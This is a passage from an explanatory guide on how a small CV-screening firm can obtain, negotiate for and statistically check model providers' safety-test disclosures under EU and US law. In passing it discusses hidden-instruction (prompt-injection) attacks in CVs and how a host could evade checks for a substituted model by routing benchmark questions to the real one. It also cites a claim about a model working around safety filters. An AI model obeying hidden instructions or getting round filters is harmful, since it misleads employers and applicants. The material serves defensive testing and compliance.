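*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026) considers almost exactly Hollin's situation, in which a recruitment system uses another company's model, without retraining it, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, a group of Italian academics and staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, broke down the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, then asked where a builder would get the answers.

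They concluded that the Annex XII information is too general for the builder to demonstrate compliance, and that the code of practice does not fix this. They argued that a builder could assess the model and take the necessary measures if it had the detail in Annex XI, such as how the provider trained the model and why it made its main design choices. Article 25 provides for written agreements to supply the missing information, but the AI Office had not yet published its recommended terms.

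A few items on the form, such as the hardware and software needed to run the model, are for builders only, so the Annex XII information isn't quite the strict subset of Annex XI that Punzi and colleagues call it. But these items concern installation, so they don't help Hollin with safety.

The researchers reached their conclusion about insufficiency by reading the legal texts, not by watching builders try to complete a file. They list user studies as future work. Their examples also suggest that a builder can answer many of the questions without the provider. For instance, Hollin can examine its assumptions about what predicts job performance by removing items from CVs one at a time and seeing how the scores change. It can also use its trial with matched CVs to look for discrimination.

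The model provider's information is harder to replace when a firm wants to know why the model behaves as it does. Suppose Hollin finds that the assistant marks down applicants with career breaks. Knowing what the training data contained and how the provider had searched it for bias could help Hollin decide whether changing the prompt was likely to solve the problem or only hide it. That information falls under Annex XI, not Annex XII.

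### What California and New York make providers publish

American law instead requires the largest model providers to publish some of their test results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

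When such a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must separately publish a framework explaining how it manages those risks. The transparency report can be part of the model's system card, so Hollin may not find a separate document.

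SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risks narrowly, as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that ranks older applicants lower would not qualify, however many people it affected. The law therefore guarantees Hollin a summary of tests that have little to do with recruitment. Providers include more relevant tests, such as those for social bias or hidden instructions, in their system cards mainly by choice.

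New York's RAISE Act will change little here. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law closely, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Some commentary still describes the version that legislators passed in June 2025, so a builder should check which version a summary describes.

#### What a federal law would add

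The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would come closer to what Hollin needs. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill on 26 March 2026. It would give the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules for providers of large or widely used models.

Under the bill, providers would have to describe the model's training data, intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, and past changes. They would also have to report its performance on public or industry-standard benchmarks, including its precautions on higher-risk subjects such as employment and hiring decisions, health, elections and housing. A provider could still leave out an unfavourable internal test, because the requirement refers to standard benchmarks.

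The bill also covers models built on other models, including through a programming interface such as the one Hollin uses. The company offering the newer model would have to link to the base model's disclosures and report its own significant changes. This would make it harder to launch a product like Composer 2 without naming its base. The company also wouldn't have to copy test results that it can't check.

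This rule may or may not apply to Hollin. The bill covers companies that provide "services from" a foundation model above certain thresholds, which could describe Hollin. But the linking rule applies to foundation models, and a CV-screening assistant isn't one in any ordinary sense. If the rule did apply, Hollin would get some official guidance and a three-month grace period as a small business. A builder using a fully open-source model might have nothing to link to, because the bill exempts those models from its disclosure rules.

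### How much providers publish in practice

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured what 13 companies disclose. Of the index's 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use afterwards. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and compiled reports themselves for companies that didn't. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

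The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nonetheless describes the drop as a decline in transparency.

The researchers changed most of the index between 2024 and 2025. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Several indicators became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for saying broadly what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

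Participation also fell, from fourteen companies that sent reports in 2024 to seven in 2025, although the researchers contacted more companies. Preparing a report had led many companies to publish information for the first time, so the drop in reports probably lowered scores. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

The group of companies changed as well. Four of the 13 had never been scored before, and two of those, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score of 14. Without them the average would have been

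(13 × 40.69 − 2 × 14) / 11 ≈ 45.5

which is still well below 58. Some companies did become less open. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which seems too much for stricter indicators alone to explain, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing figures for computing power and energy that it had disclosed a year earlier. The safest conclusion is that transparency was low in 2025 and that some of the fall was real, though the index can't show how much.

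The findings on evaluations are more useful to a product builder than the overall score.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Risk tests done before release, with results published at release | 4 |
| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
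| Overlap between its training data and its capability tests | 0 |

Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release, and an outsider could repeat only IBM's risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results may expose the company to lawsuits. The missing information on overlap between training data and test questions affects how builders should read capability scores, because a model can do well on questions it saw in training.

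All 13 companies published a change log, but six had not explained how they number and retire versions. A builder that uses a model from one of those six may struggle to tell whether an update has made its system card out of date.

The scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so Hollin should read its provider's current documents rather than rely on them. Hollin could also have an AI agent search for disclosures, as the researchers did alongside their human team for six companies. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. It was best at finding facts scattered across many web pages and worse at extracting them from long technical documents. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so someone at Hollin who understands the product would have to check its results.

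### Hollin's inventory

Hollin puts the results in a table with one row for each item. Each row gives the source's publication date or, if it has none, the date Hollin checked it. Hollin saves a copy of every document because providers revise their web pages. The entries below are invented, including the model, Tarn 4.1. Hollin completed the inventory on 4 December 2026.

| Item | Source | Version covered | Date | Gap |
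|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the model | Hollin's request logs, host's catalogue | Tarn 4.1 | 4 December 2026 | Host hasn't said whether it compresses the model or adds instructions |
| Acceptable use policy | Provider's website | All Tarn models | 2 March 2026 | None; allows recruitment if a person makes the decision |
| Builder's part of the Model Documentation Form | Provider's contact point | Tarn 4.1 | 20 August 2026 | Nothing on measures to find bias in training data |
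| Success rate of hidden instructions | System card | Tarn 4.0 | 9 June 2026 | One figure for all languages; no result for 4.1 |
| Score on a public bias benchmark | System card | Tarn 4.0 | 9 June 2026 | English only; doesn't involve CVs |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | System card | Tarn 4.0 | 9 June 2026 | Not relevant to recruitment |
| Outside evaluation of the model's safeguards | Evaluator's website | Tarn 4.0, before release | 2 June 2026 | Provider may have changed the model before selling it |
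| Changes since the previous version | Provider's change log | Tarn 4.1 | 18 August 2026 | Mentions better handling of long documents; gives no safety results |

The most serious problem, visible in the version column, is that Hollin runs Tarn 4.1 but has found test results only for Tarn 4.0. A builder that recorded only "Tarn 4" would have missed this. The mismatch is more worrying because the change log shows that the provider altered how the model handles documents, and attackers hide instructions in documents. The June figure may still be accurate for Tarn 4.1, but Hollin has no evidence for that yet.

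Some gaps also deserve more work than others. Hollin doesn't need to look for a bias benchmark in other languages, since it will learn more about how the assistant treats applicants from its own trial with matched CVs. It can leave the catastrophic-risk summary as it is. Only the host can answer the question about compression and added instructions. Hollin should ask the provider for the hidden-instruction results for Tarn 4.1, broken down by language if possible. It should record where and when it searched for them, so it can support any later statement that the provider had not published them.

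## Requesting unpublished test information and putting it in a contract

Hollin's inventory left gaps that only its suppliers can fill. The model provider may know how often hidden instructions succeed against Tarn 4.1, the version Hollin uses, and the host knows whether it compresses the model or adds instructions. Hollin can ask, but a supplier with thousands of customers needs a reason to reply to a company with 40 employees. Article 25 of the EU AI Act will give suppliers a reason from December 2027, and a narrower duty on model providers already applies.

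### Two duties in Article 25

Article 25 contains two separate duties to share information. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) strengthened both in July.

Paragraph 2 applies when one firm becomes the provider of another firm's AI system, for example by rebranding it or giving it a high-risk purpose. The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must help the new provider comply. The paragraph now lists what this help includes, where relevant: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The original provider does not have to provide this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

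Hollin might have to give this help itself. If a staffing agency sells the assistant under its own name, Hollin has to give the agency documentation. Hollin probably couldn't use the opt-out, because its assistant is already high-risk.

Paragraph 4 covers Hollin's dealings with its suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies something used in it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added "AI model" to the list of things supplied. Models were arguably already covered as components, but model providers can no longer dispute that they are covered.

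Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from paragraph 4, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. The Act doesn't explain how a firm that has simply downloaded a model should get a written agreement from the company that released it.

| | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must help | The original provider of a system that another firm has taken over | A supplier of a model, tool, service or component used in a high-risk system |
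| What it must share | Necessary information and help, including the three listed items where relevant | Whatever the system's provider needs to comply, as specified in the agreement |
| Does it need a contract? | No | Yes, in writing |
| Can it opt out in advance? | Yes, by clearly ruling out high-risk use | The text has no opt-out |
| Example | The maker of an office chatbot that an HR manager uses to rank applicants | Hollin's host and the company that trained Tarn |

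#### Fines and dates

The amending regulation added breaches of both paragraphs to Article 99(4). The maximum fine under that provision is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. If Hollin has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum is

0.03 × €4 million = €120,000

A model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

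Paragraph 4 binds both sides, and Article 25 has no defence for a buyer whose supplier won't negotiate. An authority could therefore fine Hollin for having no agreement even if the supplier had refused to sign one. A record of Hollin's requests would help its case, and member states must consider small firms' economic viability when they impose penalties.

It is less clear whether the fine applies to the host. The new wording refers to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others in the supply chain for AI systems. A cloud company that only resells access to another firm's model may be none of these.

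Both duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A supplier that refuses to sign today isn't breaching Article 25. If Hollin relied on the extra time for systems already on the market, the supplier could still argue even after December 2027 that Hollin didn't yet need the information.

Until then, Hollin's best argument is the model provider's existing duty under Article 53(1)(b) to inform product builders. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent model providers its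 first formal requests for information on 24 August. A provider that ignores Hollin's letter now takes some risk, although the Act's minimum list of information for builders doesn't include safety-test results.

### What paragraph 4 leaves open

Paragraph 4 requires an agreement but leaves most of its contents to the parties. Schnurr examines the resulting problems in a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series. The paper states that the views are Schnurr's own, but Microsoft resells other companies' models through its cloud service and would have to comply with whatever interpretation prevails.

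#### Ask the host or the model provider?

Paragraph 4 mentions only an agreement between the provider of the high-risk system and its supplier. Read literally, it requires Hollin to make separate agreements with the host and the model provider. Schnurr argues that this becomes impractical in longer supply chains and recommends passing information through existing contracts. Hollin would then make an agreement only with the host, which would get the necessary information from the model provider.

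This arrangement needs fewer contracts, and each firm deals with a company it already knows. But the law doesn't clearly require the model provider to answer the host. Schnurr acknowledges that paragraph 4 mostly doesn't address these earlier links, which depend on what the host has negotiated. A host that didn't negotiate a right to test results would have no such right to pass on.

Hollin has one host and knows which company trained its model, so it can avoid the problem by writing to both. The host has a contract with Hollin, and the model provider has the test results.

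#### Which requests are legitimate?

Schnurr proposes that a supplier should have to answer a request only if the builder needs the information for a specific duty under the Act. At a minimum, the supplier should provide relevant information that the builder can't reasonably obtain by itself. The more a component affects the risks of the finished system, the more the builder should be able to ask about it. By that measure, Hollin could ask a lot about Tarn, which reads and assesses every CV, but very little about the software that formats its invoices.

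The limit protects suppliers from many speculative questions, which could also delay replies to the important ones. But a supplier might use it as an excuse, saying that Hollin doesn't need the model's failure rate because it can test its own assistant. Hollin does need to run that test, but the supplier's result would still help. As the paper points out, information from suppliers can reveal weaknesses that tests of the finished system would miss. If Hollin knew that German documents were a particular problem, it could concentrate a limited testing budget on them.

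#### Can a supplier rule out high-risk use?

Paragraph 4 lacks the opt-out that paragraph 2 has. Schnurr would allow suppliers to exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service, and would apply paragraph 4 only to a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Schnurr argues that otherwise companies that never intended to serve high-risk markets would have to meet obligations designed for them. Some might stop supplying builders in fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

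To prevent abuse, the proposal would not let a disclaimer release a supplier from the duty if the supplier has such a contract and its marketing or other circumstances show that it knew about and accepted the high-risk use.

Even with that safeguard, the exclusion could leave paragraph 4 with very little effect. Hollin has no contract with the model provider, so the provider would owe Hollin nothing, even if it knew exactly what Hollin was building. The host has a contract with Hollin, but its standard cloud agreement doesn't mention a CV-screening assistant, so the host could deny that the contract concerned one. Each supplier could strengthen its position by adding a single sentence to its terms, and every builder would then have to comply without any supplier having a duty to help.

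The legislative history also weighs against reading an opt-out into paragraph 4. When legislators rewrote both paragraphs, they kept the opt-out in paragraph 2, added none to paragraph 4, expressly named AI models and introduced fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* describes a provisional agreement among European Parliament officials to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. If providers could opt out by editing their terms, that would largely defeat the purpose of the extension.

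The better approach would be to honour an exclusion only when the supplier enforces it. A model provider that closes the accounts of recruitment companies has left the market and shouldn't have to support products it won't supply. But a provider that knowingly collects fees from companies that make hiring tools is still in that market, even if its terms ban hiring. This dispute is less pressing for Hollin because the provider's acceptable use policy allows recruitment if a person makes the decision.

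#### What if a result is too sensitive to share?

Some test results would help attackers, such as a list of hidden instructions that work against Tarn. Hollin doesn't need that list to warn employers about the risk. Schnurr's alternatives for such material are disclosure to a regulator or a trusted third party.

Giving the information to a third party is more practical for Hollin than giving it only to a regulator. A testing firm could examine the provider's records and confirm, for example, that fewer than 5% of hidden instructions in German succeeded. Hollin could then cite a checked figure without seeing the attacks. The parties can arrange this by contract. Disclosure only to a regulator is harder to reconcile with paragraph 4, because the duty is to help the builder comply and Hollin's technical file would still have a gap. The paper concludes that the Commission would need to specify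 when disclosure to a regulator satisfies the supplier's duty.

A supplier may answer that the results are trade secrets. In the version of Article 25 on the AI Act Service Desk, paragraph 5 protects trade secrets but refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4. The omission may be a drafting error, and Hollin shouldn't rely on it, because Recital 88, which helps to interpret Article 25, also calls for suppliers' trade secrets to be protected. Hollin can ask for a summary that reveals no trade secrets.

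### Guidance that hasn't arrived

The Commission could settle much of this and has said it will try. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates the announcement to early December 2025. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the list of planned documents, which includes guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and separate guidelines on substantial modification.

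The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which covers the value chain, but gives no deadline. By August 2026 the Commission had published draft guidelines on other subjects. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists one on classifying high-risk systems and one on reporting serious incidents. The value-chain guidelines had apparently still not appeared by early December.

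The AI Office may also recommend voluntary contract terms for paragraph 4, free of charge, but it does not seem to have done so yet. Buyers may come across the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, which also offers standard clauses for cloud contracts. Those terms and clauses cover other subjects, so a builder that copied them would not have an agreement on safety information.

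Paragraph 4 bases the supplier's help on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which technical standards might have helped to define. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out by then. Hollin and its suppliers will have to agree on their own terms and adjust them later.

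### Reading the supplier's contract

Hollin should read its existing contract before it asks for anything. A model bought through a host may come with two sets of terms, the host's and the model provider's, and Hollin needs to check both. The clauses below, from an invented host agreement, cover the points that matter most to someone preparing a disclosure.

| Clause | Why it matters | What Hollin could ask for |
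|---|---|---|
| The host supplies models "as is" and doesn't guarantee their documentation | A wrong figure in a system card wouldn't breach the contract | A promise that written answers are accurate to the sender's knowledge |
| The host's total liability can't exceed 12 months' fees | If Hollin pays €60,000 a year, it can't recover more than that | A higher limit for statements the sender knew to be false |
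| Customers may use the model in hiring only if a person makes the final decision | An employer that rejects applicants automatically could put Hollin in breach | Written confirmation that Hollin's scoring is permitted |
| The host may change a model after posting a notice online | Hollin could miss the notice and keep quoting old results | Notice by email, 30 days beforehand, and access to both versions |
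| All unpublished information from the host or its suppliers is confidential | Hollin could learn of a risk and be unable to warn anyone | The exceptions set out below |

Hollin won't get everything in the last column. The confidentiality exceptions and the promise about written answers are the ones to press for, because an honest supplier gives up little by agreeing to them. A promise to cover Hollin's losses may be worth less than it sounds, because the liability limit may apply to it too and some promises of this kind are void.

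#### When secrecy conflicts with a duty to warn

The confidentiality clause can cause the most trouble. Suppose Hollin signs it and then reads in an unpublished report that the model follows hidden instructions much more often in German. If the weakness carries over to its assistant, Hollin has to disclose the risk to employers in Munich and Denver, but it has promised to keep the report secret. Withholding the information could itself require a notice under Colorado law.

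A contract can't usually prevent a firm from obeying the law, but a small company won't want to argue about that with the supplier of its only model. It is much easier to settle the exceptions before anyone sends the report. Hollin could propose this wording:

> Hollin may disclose confidential information to a public authority that is entitled to it. Hollin may also tell its customers about any limitation or risk that the law requires it to disclose, in its own words and without publishing the underlying report. Hollin may state what information it requested, when it asked and whether it received an answer.

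The last sentence reveals nothing about the model, but without it Hollin might not be free to explain why its disclosure has a gap.

If the supplier rejects the exceptions, Hollin can ask for a shorter summary that it may quote. It can also test German CVs itself and report its own results. Before testing, it should check that the agreement doesn't restrict how it may use what it learned from the confidential report, because the supplier might object that the report prompted the test.

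Refusing to receive the report would avoid the conflict, but Hollin would then be choosing not to know about a risk to applicants.

### Hollin's request

A firm seeking unpublished test information can start with the model provider's contact point for documentation, since a sales representative is less likely to know the answer. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, for example, is a web page where product builders and authorities can ask about the information in the Model Documentation Form.

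Hollin addresses its letter to the host and copies it to the model provider:

> 7 December 2026
>
> Hollin sells a CV-screening assistant to employers in the EU and Colorado. It runs on Tarn 4.1, which we buy through you. The assistant gives each applicant a score and a summary, and a recruiter decides whom to interview.
>
> Please answer these questions by 21 December. We have copied this letter to the model provider, which may need to answer some of them.
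>
> 1. How often does Tarn 4.1 follow instructions hidden in a document? Please give the number of attempts, and a separate figure for German if you have one. The system card covers only Tarn 4.0.
> 2. Has anyone tested whether Tarn 4.1 assesses people differently because of their sex, age, ethnic origin or disability? If so, what did they find?
> 3. Do you compress Tarn 4.1, add instructions to our requests or filter its answers?
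> 4. How, and how far in advance, will you tell us about changes to the model or to the way you run it?
> 5. Have you or the model provider prepared documentation for Tarn 4.1 under Colorado Senate Bill 26-189? If so, please send it.
> 6. Which of your answers may we repeat to our customers?
>
> If you don't give a test result, please tell us whether the test hasn't been done or you can't share the result.

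Each question relates to something Hollin has to do. Hollin can send the following table with the letter in case the supplier asks why Hollin needs an answer. The EU duties in the table will apply from December 2027, so for now the letter relies on Article 53(1)(b) for the questions about the model.

| Question | Who should know | What Hollin needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instructions | Model provider | Making the assistant robust and secure (AI Act, Article 15) and warning employers (Article 13) |
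| 2. Unequal treatment | Model provider | Assessing risks to fundamental rights (Article 9) |
| 3. Changes by the host | Host | Describing the system in the technical file (Article 11) |
| 4. Notice of updates | Both | Monitoring the product after sale (Article 72) and telling Colorado employers about material updates |
| 5. Colorado documentation | Both | Passing it on to employers, if the final rules keep the midstream-developer provision |
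| 6. Permission to repeat | Both | Giving employers the warnings that both laws require |

For a firm like Hollin, which developed its system without training a model, Article 9 is a better basis for a question about bias than Article 10, on data quality. Under the amended text, Article 10 covers only test data for such firms, so a supplier could reply that it doesn't require Hollin to know anything about Tarn's training data. Article 9 has no such limit, so question 2 covers what tests found and leaves out how the provider collected its data.

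Once the model provider has read the opening description of the assistant, it can't easily claim that it didn't know about the high-risk use. In Colorado, a component maker can escape a developer's duties if it has no actual knowledge of the use, so the letter could remove that protection. A cautious provider may pass the letter to its lawyers and take longer to reply. A provider that bans hiring uses may close the account, which is another reason for Hollin to read the terms before it writes.

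### An answer, an evasion and a refusal

Suppose that the model provider replies to question 1 as follows:

> We tested Tarn 4.1 in August. It followed hidden instructions in 31 of 2,000 English documents and 27 of 500 German documents. We used our default system prompt and no additional filters. You may quote these figures if you name us and the model version.

This answer is usable because it covers the right version, describes the conditions and gives numbers from which Hollin can calculate the rates, 1.6% in English and 5.4% in German. Hollin records all of this with the sender's name, the date and the permission to quote, and notes what is missing, such as the kinds of attack the provider tried. The figures are still the provider's claim about the model and don't show how often an attack on Hollin's assistant would succeed.

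The provider might instead write:

> Safety is our highest priority. All Tarn models undergo rigorous testing before release and meet or exceed industry standards. Please consult our system card for details.

This reply is evasive because the provider doesn't say whether anyone ran the test on Tarn 4.1 and refers Hollin to a card that covers the previous version. The provider also names no standard, so Hollin shouldn't tell customers that the provider has confirmed compliance with one. Hollin saves the reply, marks the question as unanswered and sends a narrower one: "Did you run this test on Tarn 4.1? Please answer yes, no, or that you can't say." If the provider gives another general assurance, Hollin records both dates and stops asking.

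A refusal can be more helpful:

> We have results by language for Tarn 4.1, but we do not share them because they could help attackers.

Hollin now knows that the results exist, who has them and why it can't see them. It records those facts and the date. It shouldn't assume that the results are bad, since the stated reason is plausible. It can propose an alternative that reveals less, such as a statement of whether the German rate is more than twice the English rate, or confirmation by a testing firm. It should also test German CVs early.

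Hollin records the date of each request and reply in its inventory and labels every question "received", "not tested", "withheld" or "no answer". It uses "not tested" only when the supplier states that it did not run the test. It uses "no answer" when the supplier does not reply, or when the host refers Hollin to the provider and the provider has not yet responded.

### When the supplier won't negotiate

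Hollin can't threaten to take away much business. It can still improve its chances, starting with the cheapest steps.

1. Reduce the request to the one or two answers that would change what Hollin does. Here these are the hidden-instruction rate for Tarn 4.1 and whether the host alters the model.
2. Ask the provider to publish the answer instead of sending it privately. The provider then doesn't need a confidentiality agreement with Hollin.
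3. Ask a large customer to send the same question. The employer in Munich may buy other services from the host and have a contact there who replies.
4. Send a joint request with other builders, perhaps through a trade association. They should share only the safety questions, since competitors who discuss prices or commercial terms can breach competition law.
5. Send the supplier a one-page draft agreement well before December 2027. It should cover the model version, notice of changes, a contact for questions, a time limit for answers and the confidentiality exceptions. If the supplier offers its own standard document instead, check it against the list of duties in Hollin's letter.
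6. If the answer still doesn't come, test the assistant more heavily, limit what it does, or compare other models before renewing the contract.

Hollin can complain to a regulator, though an employer's question may work better. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets firms that build AI systems on another company's model report alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. Under Article 89(2), which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the complaint must give the provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for thinking the provider broke them.

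This channel would suit a complaint about a provider that refused to supply the basic documentation for builders. A complaint about one missing test result would be weaker, because the Act's minimum list doesn't include that result. Hollin would have to argue that it couldn't understand the model's limitations without it.

Hollin can't use the channel to complain about a missing agreement under Article 25(4), even after December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* won't help either, because it handles only AI systems that the AI Office supervises exclusively. Hollin would have to complain to the national authority that supervises its own product, and that authority might first ask to see Hollin's technical file.

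A complaint is also unlikely to stay anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that two of the AI Office's three routes require complainants to give their names, and that the office keeps case files for ten years after closing them. Hollin would be naming itself in a dispute with the company that trained its only model. It should probably complain only if a provider withholds documentation the Act plainly requires, and save the correspondence in case an authority later asks why the file is incomplete.

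## Checking the provider's claims

Suppose the model provider answers Hollin's letter in full, reporting that Tarn 4.1 followed hidden instructions in 31 of 2,000 English documents and 27 of 500 German ones, and allows Hollin to quote both figures. Before quoting them, Hollin should check what it can. The figures might be wrong, or the host might be running a different model. Even accurate figures for the model might not hold for an assistant with its own prompt and filter. Hollin can investigate much of this with the access it already pays for, but it has to depend on an outside evaluator or a regulator for the rest.

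### What ordinary access can settle

Hollin can send text to the model and read the reply. The table sorts typical system-card claims by how far that gets it.

| Claim about the model | What Hollin can do | What Hollin can't do |
|---|---|---|
| It can read documents of up to 500 pages | Send one and ask about the last page | Nothing that matters here |
| It scored 92% on a public bias benchmark | Run the same questions | Match the provider's settings, unless the card gives them |
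| It refuses 99% of harmful requests | Write similar requests and count the refusals | Use the provider's private prompts and scoring rules |
| It follows hidden instructions in 1.6% of English documents | Hide instructions in CVs | Repeat the provider's attacks |
| It can't design a new weapon, even without safeguards | Almost nothing | Remove the safeguards |
| It worked around safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of internal tasks | Nothing | See the provider's logs |
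| An outside evaluator agreed that a risk was low | Read the evaluator's own report | See the evidence behind it |

Hollin should read the acceptable use policy before sending harmful requests in bulk, because the provider may mistake the test for an attack and close the account.

Ordinary access is better for refuting claims than for confirming them. If a card states that the model ignores white text in PDFs, one case in which the model acts on such text disproves the claim. But if the model refuses a hundred requests for dangerous chemistry, Hollin has learned only that the safeguards worked on those requests.

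Hollin should first check the provider's claims that its own disclosure relies on. For a CV-screening assistant, those are the claims about hidden instructions, invented facts and unequal treatment.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a provider reports no failures in n independent trials, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is zero. The same rule made Hollin's own attack tests expensive.

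| Trials without a failure | Claim they support |
|---|---|
| 60 | Fails less than 5% of the time |
| 300 | Fails less than 1% of the time |
| 3,000 | Fails less than once in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Fails less than once in 10,000 |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test that paired 300 harmful requests, such as asking for election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as asking for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

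If Anthropic ran each prompt once, the results on the 300 harmful requests support the claim that Opus 4.7 mishandles fewer than 1% of requests like these, but not the claim that it never does. Sonnet's 99.8% means one failure in 600, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for no failures in 600. A difference of one failure is too small to show which model is safer.

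The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the claim covers. Thirty prompts run ten times each produce 300 responses, but a model that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again. In the worst case, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which support only a claim of "below 10%". A builder should therefore ask how many different prompts the provider used as well as how many responses it counted.

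When a test does find failures, a standard approximation for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 5.4% ± 2.0 percentage points for the provider's German documents and 1.6% ± 0.5 points for the English ones. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Hollin should test German CVs first.

### When the builder gets a different answer

Suppose the provider also reports that Tarn 4.1 adds an invented fact to 0.5% of its document summaries. Hollin has its assistant summarise 600 CVs, compares each summary with the original and finds nine that mention a qualification the applicant never claimed. At the provider's rate it should have found about three. The chance of finding nine or more is

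P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(600, k) × 0.005ᵏ × 0.995⁶⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.004

If 0.5% were the right rate for these CVs, chance alone would produce a result this bad about 0.4% of the time. This doesn't mean that the provider's claim has a 99.6% chance of being false.

The calculation treats 0.5% as exact, but the provider estimated it from a sample too. If the provider found 10 failures in 2,000 summaries and both tests had the same underlying failure rate, at least nine of the 19 failures would fall in Hollin's 600 summaries about 1.7% of the time. A result this bad is also more likely to appear by chance if Hollin checks more claims. If it tests 20 accurate claims, the chance that at least one looks this bad is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or about 8%.

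The most likely explanation is that the two firms used different documents. Suppose the model invents facts in 0.25% of summaries of plain text and 2.75% of summaries of two-column pages, where it sometimes attaches a date or certificate to the wrong job. One in ten of the provider's documents had two columns, but half of Hollin's CVs do:

Provider: 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 2.75% = 0.5%

Hollin: 0.5 × 0.25% + 0.5 × 2.75% = 1.5%, or nine in 600

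Both results are then correct. Employers need Hollin's result because it comes from CVs. The firms may also have counted differently. Hollin might count "fluent German" as an invention when the CV says "good German", while the provider might ignore such exaggerations.

Hollin can read the nine failures and check whether they share a layout or language. If they do, it should test whether the pattern holds on fresh CVs, since a pattern in nine cases can easily be a coincidence. It can also summarise some ordinary documents of the kind the provider probably used. If the failure rate on those is still well above 0.5%, Hollin has good reason to doubt the provider's figure. It should send the provider the examples and include its own result whenever it repeats the provider's figure.

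Finding three failures wouldn't have confirmed the provider's figure either. If the true rate were 1%, twice what the provider reported, a test with 600 CVs would produce seven or more failures, enough to look suspicious, only about 39% of the time. Hollin could say its result was consistent with the provider's, but would need a larger test to say much more.

### Is the host serving the stated model?

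A host could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the one the customer chose. The model identifier in Hollin's logs would stay the same, but the provider's test results would apply to only some of the responses Hollin receives.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines ways to detect whether a host has substituted a cheaper model, including asking the model what it is, running benchmarks and comparing the probabilities it gives to words. It also considers how a host might evade these checks, such as by using the cheaper model for randomly chosen requests, compressing the real one, or recognising benchmark questions and sending only those to the real model. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of a model's identity.

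#### Comparing responses with a trusted copy

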